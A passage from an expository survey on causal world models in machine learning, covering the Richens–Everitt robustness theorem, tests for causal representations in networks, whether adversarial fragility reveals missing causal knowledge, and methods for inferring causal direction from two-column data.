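|P′(vᵢ|paᵢ) − P(vᵢ|paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

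The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ when δ is small. The exact graph and probabilities can therefore be recovered from an agent with no regret, but weak causal links may go undetected if the agent has some regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

### Extracting the model from choices

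The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. For the first country in the table, suppose an agent decides whether to fit a heater to the instruments of a station it cannot see. The heater does not affect the temperature outside. The utility is 1 if the agent fits a heater at a cold station or leaves it out at a mild one, and 0 otherwise.

An experimenter wants to know p, the probability of cold if someone places the station at a high site. The experimenter tells the agent that the station will go to a high site with probability q, and that otherwise its surroundings will be made mild. The expected utility of fitting the heater, minus that of leaving it out, is:

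q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

The best choice therefore switches when q = 1/(2p). If the agent starts fitting the heater at q = 0.556, then p must be 0.9. A similar experiment at a low site, with cold surroundings as the alternative, gives a probability of 0.2. So altitude affects temperature, and since the graph can't contain loops, temperature doesn't affect altitude. In a third experiment, the altitude is left alone and 55 per cent of stations are cold, so half of them must be high.

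An agent that had the causal direction backwards could fit the observed data just as well. But if it learned that someone had moved the station to a low site, it would still expect cold with probability 0.55, so it would install the heater. That choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for leaving the heater out.

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch at any q for which 2pq − 1 is between −0.1 and 0.1. A switch at q = 0.556 then shows only that p is between 0.81 and 0.99. Richens and Everitt tested their extraction method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables. For longer causal chains, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works backwards.

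### What the theorem assumes

The class of shifts is very large because mixtures of local interventions can produce any distribution over the environment's variables. None of the robustness tests described so far comes close to covering it. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove this.

They also assume that no single policy is best under every distribution. This rules out tasks where the agent sees everything its utility depends on. Sorting clearly drawn stars and moons is close to such a task, because the shape determines the answer wherever the picture came from. A classifier could be very robust on such a task without representing what causes what. The words "almost all" also exclude finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another variable and never the average utility.

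Telling the agent which shift has occurred is less realistic. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied there that coping with an unknown shift is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must also have learned a causal model. The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that such agents are possible. The agent with the heater has no inputs, so it could never detect a shift. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what an agent's memory must contain when the agent has to infer the situation from experience.

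The same post disputes that masking is a local intervention, because fixing an input at a constant value would also change the input's other effects. This objection matters little to the proof as long as masking is listed separately, as in the restatement in *Math for AI safety* (2026).

The most important objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour, not internal structure. The experimenter chooses the variables, and the method reconstructs the agent's implied beliefs about them. Economists can similarly derive a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person calculates with one. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it would resemble a mechanism. Richens and Everitt say that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is a weaker claim than that the agent uses one.

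Richens and Everitt mention adversarial robustness as an example of a shift that interventions can describe, but small changes to an input are only a tiny part of the theorem's class of shifts. A network that withstands small pixel changes therefore hasn't met the theorem's condition and need not have a causal model. The theorem also doesn't imply that a network fooled by such changes lacks one. It implies that an agent without a good enough causal model will exceed the regret bound under some shift, not necessarily a small pixel change. The agent in the theorem is also given the shift, and a classifier given the exact amount an attacker had added to each pixel could subtract it.

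### Agents that act over time

The original theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This condition holds for most classification tasks but not for a robot that moves objects. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

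Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the many shifts with many goals. Their agent sees the full state s of its environment, and its actions a affect the next state s′. A goal can have up to n steps, and the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering choices between incompatible goals, such as having an action succeed at most k times or more than k times, an experimenter can estimate the probability P of each transition. The error is at most:

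√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of 501 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate goals can be optimal at them without having learned any transition probabilities.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no imperfect agent can satisfy such a bound on all goals. They prove this for agents that choose actions based on the current state and the goal, because any such imperfect agent will exceed the allowed failure rate on some long enough goal. The objection applies more to the theorem's statement than to its proof, which needs only a small set of goals of limited length. Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure takes each transition's true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but cannot discover an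 unknown environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average and allows agents to choose at random. Its result recovers the effects of actions but not, in general, counterfactuals. It also doesn't reveal causal links between variables within the same state. For example, an agent could know how each of its actions changes a station's altitude and temperature, and the experimenter still couldn't tell whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude.

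"Causal" is therefore a weaker claim in these later theorems than in the original one. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains that if an agent sees the full state and nothing hidden influences both its action and the outcome, then P(s′|s, a) and P(s′|s, do(a)) are equal. An ordinary predictive model can then learn the effects of actions from enough data on the relevant states and actions. Modeling mechanisms separately should help mainly when data are scarce or when the agent considers new combinations of actions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found a similar pattern. With full observation and the same training data, models without a causal graph did as well under changed conditions as models with one. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout of the environment changed.

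### Looking inside a trained network

Whether a network has a causal representation is an empirical question. The most common test is decoding, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a variable from the network's internal activity. Success shows that the activity contains information about the variable, but the network may not use that information. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, described earlier, could represent an item of clothing while relying completely on the digit above it.

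A decoder may also pick up a correlated variable. If a network in the first country above represented only temperature, a decoder that read "cold" as "high" and "mild" as "low" would still get the altitude right for 85 per cent of stations.

Intervening on the representation is a stronger test than decoding it. Researchers edit the network's internal activity as if a variable had changed, then check whether its predictions change as they should. For the weather stations, editing the representation of altitude should change the predicted temperature, but editing the representation of temperature should not change the predicted altitude. A network that used one internal quantity for both would fail the second check, even if a decoder could recover both variables accurately.

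Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language-model architecture to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could decode the state of the board from the network's activity. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions unlike any in the training data. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board, but weaker evidence that it had a full causal model, because, as Richens and colleagues explicitly note, representing a state is different from predicting how actions change it.

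A fuller test would use a simulated environment, where the true result of every intervention is known. Researchers would edit one variable at a time, then combinations that never occurred in training, and compare the network's predictions with the simulator's. They would also need control edits of the same size in random directions, to check whether an arbitrary disturbance has the same effect. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao et al., 2025) offers a related score for whether a learned representation identifies causal variables and is useful for causal tasks. A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may store the variable in a form the researchers did not find.

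## Does adversarial fragility show that a causal representation is missing?

The argument from adversarial examples to missing causal knowledge has three premises:

1. The perturbation leaves unchanged whatever causally determines the object's class.
2. The model's prediction changes.
3. A model whose predictions rested only on causal features would not change its prediction.

If all three are true, the model relies on non-causal features. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (*CausalAdv*, 2021) defend a version of this conclusion, tracing fragility to spurious correlations and saying that people are immune because they are more sensitive to causal relations than to statistical associations. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) also credits human robustness to causal inference. A stronger conclusion is that a fragile model has no causal representation.

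The second premise is true by the definition of an adversarial example. The other two are weaker than they seem, and the stronger conclusion would not follow even if both were true.

### Does the class cause the image?

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwriting is anticausal because the reader infers what the writer intended to write, such as a 7, from the image that intention caused.

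In a labelled photograph of a dog, the dog causes the photograph, and the photograph causes an annotator to type "dog". The premise that a perturbation leaves the class unchanged can therefore mean that it doesn't change the animal, or that it doesn't change the label an annotator would give.

If the class is a fact about the animal, the premise is true, because editing a photograph cannot change which animal stood in front of the camera. But the premise proves too much, because it also holds when someone paints a cat over the dog, and nobody would fault a model for answering "cat" in that case.

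On this reading no pixel causes the class, so "causal features" has to mean something else, presumably features that the class itself produces. But a dog produces faint patterns in the pixels as well as a visible outline. Whether a small change can reverse a feature and whether the animal produced it are separate matters, as these invented examples show:

| | A small change can reverse it | Only a large change can reverse it |
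|---|---|---|
| Produced by the animal | Faint pattern from the fur | Outline |
| Not produced by the animal | Slight tint from the camera used for most dog photographs | Grass in the background |

A network that relies on the faint fur pattern is fragile, but the dog causes that pattern just as much as it causes the outline.

If the class is instead whatever an annotator would say, the premise becomes an empirical claim about people, which experiments can test.

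Zhang and colleagues use a different graph. Content causes both the label and the image, while style causes only the image and covers everything else that shapes it. Content and style are independent, but they become correlated once the image is known, just as flat batteries and broken starters are correlated among cars that will not start. They attribute adversarial fragility to networks learning the resulting link between style and label.

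However, a perfect causal reasoner would use that link too. If a photograph shows a dark animal, learning that the light was dim makes it less likely that the animal is black. The graph also has an arrow directly from the perturbation to the image, so an attacker can change the image without changing either content or style. A network might respond wrongly to the perturbation even if it has learned nothing spurious about style.

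### Small changes also affect people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people adversarial images for about 63 milliseconds each. The researchers had designed the images to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' inputs roughly as the eye does. Each colour value changed by 32 of the 256 levels, four times the usual limit of 8.

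In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked images than on the originals. To check whether the changes only made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also tried the same perturbations upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the upright version. In another test, both available answers were wrong, and people chose the one the attack targeted more often than chance. With unlimited time, the perturbations generally did not change people's answers.

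In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. They showed people two copies of one photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong class, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A network not used to build the attack chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

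The effect on people is real but tiny, and some other apparent agreement between people and networks has a more ordinary explanation. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a machine will label such images, including ones that look like television static. Anticipating the machine's label is different from being fooled by the image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answers people saw. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, where people shown the same pair of images chose differently depending on which class the question named.

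These experiments don't show that the perturbations changed the class. People who classified single images from the 2023 study made few errors even at 16 levels. The assumption that perturbations leave the class unchanged is weaker for the small images that robustness tests often use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that attacked CIFAR-10 images that fool leading networks often fool people too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an audience that consistently misclassified two attacked images in the same way as the model, although the changes were within the standard limit of 8/255. Two images shown to an audience are weak evidence, but the larger 2024 result supports the same conclusion. Benchmarks probably count some errors against robust networks on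 images where a person would also change the label.

People can predict what happens when someone moves, covers or repaints an object, so they have causal representations of objects if anything does. Small perturbations still sway them slightly. A defender of the premise about causal features can reply that the gap between 52 and 85.3 per cent matters more than the fact that both exceed 50, and that causal knowledge may explain the gap.

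Adversarial fragility may show that a causal representation is missing, but people and networks differ in many other ways. Veerabadran and colleagues list people's richer experience, wider range of tasks, explicit information about depth and objects, and feedback connections in the brain. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network's answer. Nobody can do this for a brain, so all the attacks tried on people were designed against networks. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might be vulnerable to attacks designed against people.

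### The right variables, estimated unstably

A model can have a perfect causal model, use only the right variables and still be fragile. Suppose an instrument takes two measurements of an object. The object's type t is +1 or −1, and b is the brightness of the light:

x₁ := b + t

x₂ := b + 1.01t

A model that knows these equations can solve them for the causes:

t = 100(x₂ − x₁)

b = x₁ − t

With b = 3 and t = 1, the measurements are 4 and 4.01, and the model recovers both causes exactly. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by half a per cent, to 3.99, the model outputs t = −1 and b = 5, which reverses the classification.

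Nothing in this model is spurious. Its equations correctly predict what would happen if someone turned up the light or swapped the object. But the two types produce almost the same measurements, so working backwards from them magnifies any error a hundredfold.

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, describe this as a general hazard of anticausal prediction. Even when a mechanism is stable, inverting it can be an ill-posed problem, meaning that small changes in the data can produce large changes in the solution. The premise that a causally grounded prediction would not change is therefore true only if the image determines the class stably. It probably does for ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, since people can tell them apart, but the argument needs this fact about the task as an extra premise.

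Networks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the features in the data. Gorton and Lewis attacked small networks that only had to copy their inputs through a narrow layer. The attacks worked even though there was no label for a spurious feature to predict. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses a group of networks to identify what it calls adversarial bugs, which are adversarial examples that neither add nor remove a non-robust feature. Like Nakkiran's examples, these bugs undercut even the weaker conclusion, because an attack can change a prediction without showing that the network relies on a non-causal feature.

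### Information that the output does not use

Even if an attack exposes reliance on a non-causal feature, it tests only how the network gets from the image to its answer, and the network may represent things it doesn't use for that answer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, networks that relied on the background had still learned to recognise birds. In an extreme case, a system could have an accurate physics simulator and a separate, fragile image classifier, and fooling the classifier would provide no evidence about the simulator.

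Robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't show that a causal representation is present, either. A classifier that answered "dog" to every image would withstand every attack without representing anything. The Richens–Everitt theorem doesn't support the inference, since it concerns a far wider range of changes than adversarial attacks.

### Robust networks that rely more on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training a model against attacks often increases its reliance on shortcuts. If fragility came from the same spurious correlations that cause shortcuts, this training should reduce that reliance.

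Their explanation starts from a linear model. With weights wᵢ and a budget ε, an ℓ∞ attack can shift the score by at most ε × Σ |wᵢ|, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. For an ℓ₂ attack, the limit is:

ε × √(Σ wᵢ²)

Suppose one core feature determines the outcome, and three spurious features match it almost exactly in training. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of 0.25 on each of the four. Both versions predict almost equally well on the training distribution. An ℓ₂ attack of size ε can shift the first version's score by up to ε, but the second's by only up to 0.5ε, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation among four features. Adversarial training with ℓ₂ attacks therefore favours the model that gets three-quarters of its score from spurious features.

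Spreading the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack, since 4 × 0.25 is still 1. But the worst shift shrinks if the spurious features vary on a larger scale. If their values are three times as large, each needs only a third of the weight, and the worst shift again falls to 0.5ε. In photographs, a background that fills most of the frame might have this effect.

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by comparing 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each kind of attack, with ordinary ones. One test used objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the object's own class or a random class, and measured how much accuracy dropped with the random backgrounds. For another test, they used Waterbirds and retrained only the last layer.

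| Networks that relied on backgrounds more than an ordinary network | ℓ₂ training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the pasted-background test, random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7 per cent and that of the ResNet-50 trained against the largest ℓ₂ attacks by 18.9 per cent.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, so the researchers also compared each network's accuracy on changed images with its own accuracy on ImageNet. Blur and noise, which leave the link between object and background intact, reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in adversarially trained and ordinary networks. Photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions reduced it more in the adversarially trained networks. A general loss of quality is therefore unlikely to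 explain the larger drop.

A spurious correlation can even protect a network from adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint, and most images in the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the same correlation. The researchers accept that the tints may differ from the features that make networks fragile. Even so, the result shows that fragility and shortcut learning are separate problems, because a network can become less fragile while its shortcut learning gets worse.

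The trade-off is not universal. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the spurious correlation was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier more accurate on balanced test data. When the correlation was very strong, this happened only if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, though on synthetic data. Fragility is a poor measure of how much a network depends on shortcuts, because reducing fragility can either increase or decrease that dependence.

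### Defences built on causal graphs

A causal explanation of adversarial fragility would gain support if defences based on it worked well. Zhang and colleagues' defence adds a term to the loss used in adversarial training. For this term, a second classifier predicts the label from an estimate of the image's style, on both original and attacked images. Without this term and one other optional term, the method is ordinary adversarial training.

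On CIFAR-10, the causal term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.58 to 51.56 per cent. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses the network's own predictions as targets, raised accuracy from 52.46 to 54.09 per cent. Accuracy was only 0.14 points lower under an attack designed against the defence than under a standard attack, so the gain does not seem to come merely from confusing the usual attacks. However, these are the developers' own tests, and the gain is small. The extra training images described earlier raised robust accuracy by nearly 9 points on the same dataset without a causal term.

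It is also unclear whether the causal idea produced the gain. The "style" estimate comes from directions in the network's internal representation that the main classifier ignores. There is no check that these directions correspond to lighting, texture or any other aspect of style. Training a second classifier on them might help only because it makes more of the representation resistant to attack. A fair test would compare this term with an equally complex one that had no causal motivation.

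Other defences use different causal tools. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) says that earlier causal defences needed extra supervision or complicated graphs, or ran parallel to existing adversarial training, and offers a simpler causal penalty. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) adapts instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate effects despite hidden confounders, to estimate causal features. It then builds these features into networks that already have adversarial training. New proposals still appear, such as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026). Schölkopf and colleagues favour the causal approach, but their 2021 paper still listed compelling evidence of its advantages over purely statistical representations as a task for future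 research.

### Checking an answer against a causal model

Kilbertus and colleagues make a better case for linking adversarial fragility to a missing causal representation, because their argument does not depend on calling fragile features spurious. They argue that a feedforward network tries to get directly from effect to cause in a fixed number of steps. A safer method would be to guess a cause, use a causal model to work out what it would produce, and compare the result with the input. For example, a program could classify a photograph of a cat by rendering objects from a large library at every angle until one matched, and slight noise in the photograph would never make a teapot the best match.

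They prove that such a search "cannot be fooled" if the causal model is exact and the set of possible causes is finite. The search either finds a cause that would produce the input or reports that none exists.

Despite this guarantee, the search can return a cause that is possible but wrong. In the example with two measurements, a search that allowed a brightness of 5 would return t = −1, because that object in that light would produce the altered measurements. Exact matching would also reject any photograph with a little camera noise that the renderer did not reproduce. A usable version has to accept near matches, which is safe only if different classes never produce nearly identical images. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that reliable causal models and efficient searches are both hard to obtain.

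Still, the idea fits some of the evidence. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations fooled people who had 63 milliseconds to look but generally failed on people who could keep looking, as one would expect if extra time lets people check a first impression. Kilbertus and colleagues also cite several defences that became more robust by searching a learned image generator for a match. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) continues in this direction with a classifier that models an image as the joint product of its label, any perturbation and other factors. Kilbertus and colleagues' remark that adversarial examples had appeared almost only in anticausal tasks is weaker support, since they also say that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

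This version of the argument supports a limited conclusion. If a class is easy to tell from the image and a tiny change still overturns a network's answer, the network did not reach that answer by an adequate check against an accurate model of how images arise. It may have no such model, one that doesn't affect its output, or one that it uses poorly to infer what produced an image.

Fragility is weak evidence that a network lacks a causal representation, because almost every network with ordinary training is fragile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 per cent of networks without a causal representation are fragile, and 70 per cent of networks with one. If the two kinds are equally common, finding that a network is fragile raises the probability that it lacks a causal representation only from 50 to 58 per cent.

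Looking inside the network during an attack would be more informative. Researchers could first use the editing experiments described earlier to check for a causal representation of features such as an animal's shape and the lighting. They could then attack the image and see where the error begins. If the representation of shape stayed the same while the answer changed, the fault would be in how the network uses that representation to produce its answer. If the representation of shape changed too, but edits to it still had the right effects, the network would have a working causal model but an unstable way of fitting it to images.

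## Telling cause from effect with two columns of numbers

Researchers can pose a causal question whose answer they already know instead of searching a network for causal knowledge. In the simplest case, the data are a table with two columns, X and Y, and the task is to decide which variable causes the other. In the weather station example described earlier, which Mooij and colleagues also use, X is altitude and Y is average temperature. A person can answer immediately from the column headings, but a method that receives only the numbers has to rely on their joint distribution.

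Mooij and colleagues assume that the two variables are statistically dependent and that exactly one of them causes the other. This rules out confounding, selection bias, and feedback like that between warming and melting sea ice, where each affects the other. The rows are independent draws, so methods can't use time order to identify the cause. Methods for tables with more columns often test whether two variables become independent once a third is held fixed, which can't be done with only two columns.

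### Why the data alone cannot decide

Suppose that X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that:

Y := X + E

The noise E is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and it is independent of X. Y then has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1. Now reverse the arrow. Let Y be normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and let:

X := 0.5Y + E′

Here E′ is independent of Y and has variance 0.5. X has variance 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and its covariance with Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Means, variances and covariance completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models generate exactly the same data. They disagree about interventions:

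| Intervention | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| do(X=2) | Y has mean 2 and variance 1 | Y has mean 0 and variance 2 |
| do(Y=2) | X has mean 0 and variance 1 | X has mean 1 and variance 0.5 |

More rows would not help tell cause from effect. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *CDFM* that any joint distribution of two variables, normal or not, fits a structural causal model in both directions. Mooij and colleagues show how to build such a model for continuous variables. In their construction, E is the percentile of y among all cases with the same x. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x is, so E is independent of x, and x and E together determine y. The same construction works with the columns swapped.

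A method therefore has to assume something about which functions or kinds of noise occur in the world, and its answers are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Additive noise models

An additive noise model requires the effect to be a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause:

Y := f(X) + E

Changing X can then shift the distribution of Y but cannot change its spread or shape. This restriction is often enough to tell which variable is the cause. For example, if Y := X + E as before, but X and E are each uniform between −1 and 1, the noise spreads Y over an interval of width 2 for any value of X. The best prediction of X from Y is still 0.5Y, but the size of its errors depends on Y. X can be anywhere from −1 to 1 when Y is 0, but must be between 0.9 and 1 when Y is 1.9, so no additive noise model from Y to X fits these data.

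Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2009 that a curved function usually breaks the tie too, even when the cause and the noise are both normal. Their method, as Mooij and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Regress Y on X, which means estimating the average of Y at each value of X.
2. Subtract this estimate from each y to get the residuals.
3. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
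4. Do the same with the columns swapped.
5. Choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

A correlation coefficient is no use in the third step, because a good regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the input in both directions. Mooij and colleagues mainly use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares every row i with every row j:

HSIC = (1/(N−1)²) Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

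Lᵢⱼ is near 1 if rows i and j have similar residuals and near 0 if their residuals are far apart. K̄ᵢⱼ measures the similarity of their inputs in the same way, but with averages subtracted, so it is positive for unusually similar inputs and negative for unusually different ones. The sum is large if rows with similar inputs tend to have similar residuals. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if residuals and inputs are fully independent.

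Mooij and colleagues illustrate the method with Y := tanh(X) + E, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. X and E are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At every value of X, Y is normal with standard deviation 0.5. In the reverse direction, when Y is 0, X has a symmetric distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.67. When Y is 1.5, the standard deviation is about 0.60 and the distribution has a longer tail towards large values, because tanh is nearly flat there and many values of X would produce much the same Y. The residuals therefore depend on the input only in the wrong direction, but the difference between 0.67 and 0.60 is small and could easily be missed in a small sample.

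Mooij and colleagues prove that a version of the method finds the right direction with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, if an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction and the regression error shrinks to zero. The hard part of the proof is that errors in the estimated function make the residuals depend slightly on the input even in the true direction.

The assumption is sensitive to the choice of units. If Y := exp(X + E), then the logarithm of Y follows an additive noise model, but Y itself doesn't, because its spread grows with X. The method's answer could change if someone recorded Y instead of its logarithm, although the causal direction would be the same. A wider class, location-scale noise models, lets the cause change the spread of the noise:

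Y := f(X) + g(X)·N

*Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) adapts the method to this class by dividing each residual by the estimated standard deviation of Y at that value of X. The paper also points out that the residuals may clearly depend on the input in both directions. A rule that always returns a direction will still return one in this case, but dependence in both directions is better read as a warning of a confounder or an unsuitable model.

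### Methods based on the slope of the function

Information-geometric causal inference needs no noise at all. In its simplest form, it assumes that Y = f(X) exactly, where f is increasing and both variables run from 0 to 1. It also assumes that the places where X's values cluster have nothing to do with the places where f is steep. With p(x) as the density of X and f′ as the slope of f, this means:

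∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx

The average slope of f is 1, so the average logarithm of the slope is negative unless f is a straight line. The method therefore chooses X as the cause if the left-hand side is negative. The corresponding quantity for the other direction has the same size and opposite sign.

Suppose that X is uniform and Y := X². The slope is 2x, and the average of log 2x is log 2 − 1, or −0.31, so the method correctly gives X as the cause. Now suppose that X has density 2x, so that its values cluster where the function is steep. The average becomes log 2 − 0.5, or +0.19, and the method gives Y as the cause. The function and the true direction have not changed, but the distribution of X violates the assumption.

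One common estimator sorts the rows by x and averages the logarithm of the slope between neighbouring points. In real data, noise makes these slopes erratic, and rounding creates repeated values for which the slope is zero or undefined. The user must also choose whether to scale the columns to the same range or the same variance, which amounts to choosing a uniform or a normal distribution as the reference. Mooij and colleagues found that this choice affected results on simulated data more than the choice of estimator did.

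Regression-error methods rely on a similar idea but allow some noise. They put both columns on the same scale, predict each from the other, and choose the direction with the smaller mean squared error. The two errors are equal when the relationship is a straight line, so these methods also need a curved relationship.

To see why the errors differ, suppose X runs from 0 to 1 and Y is f(X) plus a little noise of variance s², where f has slope 0.5 on the first half of the range and 1.5 on the second. The mean squared error in predicting Y from X is s². In predicting X from Y, noise of size e causes an error of about e divided by the slope, so the mean squared error is 4s² on the flatter half and 0.44s² on the steeper half. If X is uniform, the average is 2.22s², which is larger than s², so the method correctly identifies X as the cause. If 90 per cent of X's values are on the steeper half, the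 average is only 0.8s², and the method wrongly identifies Y. The argument also assumes that each error is a small step along the curve, so too much noise can invalidate it.

### Description length

Another family of methods starts from the idea that a system is simplest to describe in its causal order. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect are independent, knowing one does not help to shorten the description of the other. When X causes Y, this implies:

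K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)), up to a constant

In the tanh example, describing the data in the causal direction takes two normal distributions and one function. The reverse description requires an unfamiliar distribution for Y and a distribution for X whose spread and shape change with Y. However, the two sides of the inequality can be equal, as in the linear-Gaussian case, and no program can compute K in general.

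Practical methods replace K with the number of bits that a chosen coding scheme needs for the actual data. If M is the fitted model, the total for X causing Y is:

L(X→Y) = L(M) + L(X|M) + L(Y|X, M)

In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) argue that leading methods based on description length barely measure the length of the cause's own description. LCUBE gives both columns the same length by definition, SLOPE encodes the cause as if its values were uniform, and COMIC encodes it as if they were normal. The decision then depends almost entirely on how well one column predicts the other, which makes these methods similar to those that compare regression errors. Brogueira and Figueiredo instead estimate how many bits are needed to reproduce the cause column to a precision suited to its distribution.

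The coding scheme in SLOPE and LCUBE also assumes that residuals are normally distributed. If the noise in the true causal direction has a different distribution, encoding it takes extra bits, which count against that direction.

### The same data, opposite answers

*Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026) compared many of these methods on simulated pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method chose the right direction. Guessing would score 50.

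| Method | Additive noise | Spread of noise depends on X | Multiplicative noise | Random functions | Linear and polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of residuals | 100 | 3 | 5 | 78 | 37 |
| Information-geometric, equal ranges | 20 | 34 | 11 | 37 | 92 |
| Information-geometric, equal variances | 100 | 99 | 100 | 38 | 68 |
| Regression error (polynomial) | 92 | 8 | 4 | 57 | 85 |
| Description length (quantile regression) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 62 | 51 |
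| Each column on its own | 94 | 95 | 99 | 35 | 68 |

A score of 3 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The pairs contain a consistent asymmetry, but under the method's assumption it indicates the wrong causal direction. Someone with real data would usually not know which column of the table applied, and a method that is wrong 97 times in 100 gives answers just as definite as one that is right.

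Small implementation details also affect scores. The regression-error method in a widely used software package is supposed to fit a cubic polynomial but omits the linear and squared terms. Restoring a full polynomial raised the average score across twelve collections from 43 to 61 per cent.

The last row of the table is a control that uses only how tightly the values in each column cluster, and ignores how the columns relate to each other. It is right at least 94 per cent of the time in the first three collections, so the simulators must have given causes and effects differently shaped distributions. The rule is a shortcut in the sense used for image classifiers, and in the fourth collection it is right only 35 per cent of the time. Daniušis's own method avoids this shortcut by replacing the values in each column with their ranks, which gives both columns the same distribution. Using ranks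 also keeps the answer the same whether someone recorded a quantity or its logarithm.

### Classifiers trained on labelled pairs

If nobody knows which asymmetry to look for, a classifier might learn one from examples. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht (2014), in *The Randomized Causation Coefficient*, treated each two-column table as a single training example, labelled with its causal relationship. Tables differ in length, so the method first turns each one into a list of numbers of fixed length by averaging a set of functions φ over its n rows:

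μ = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

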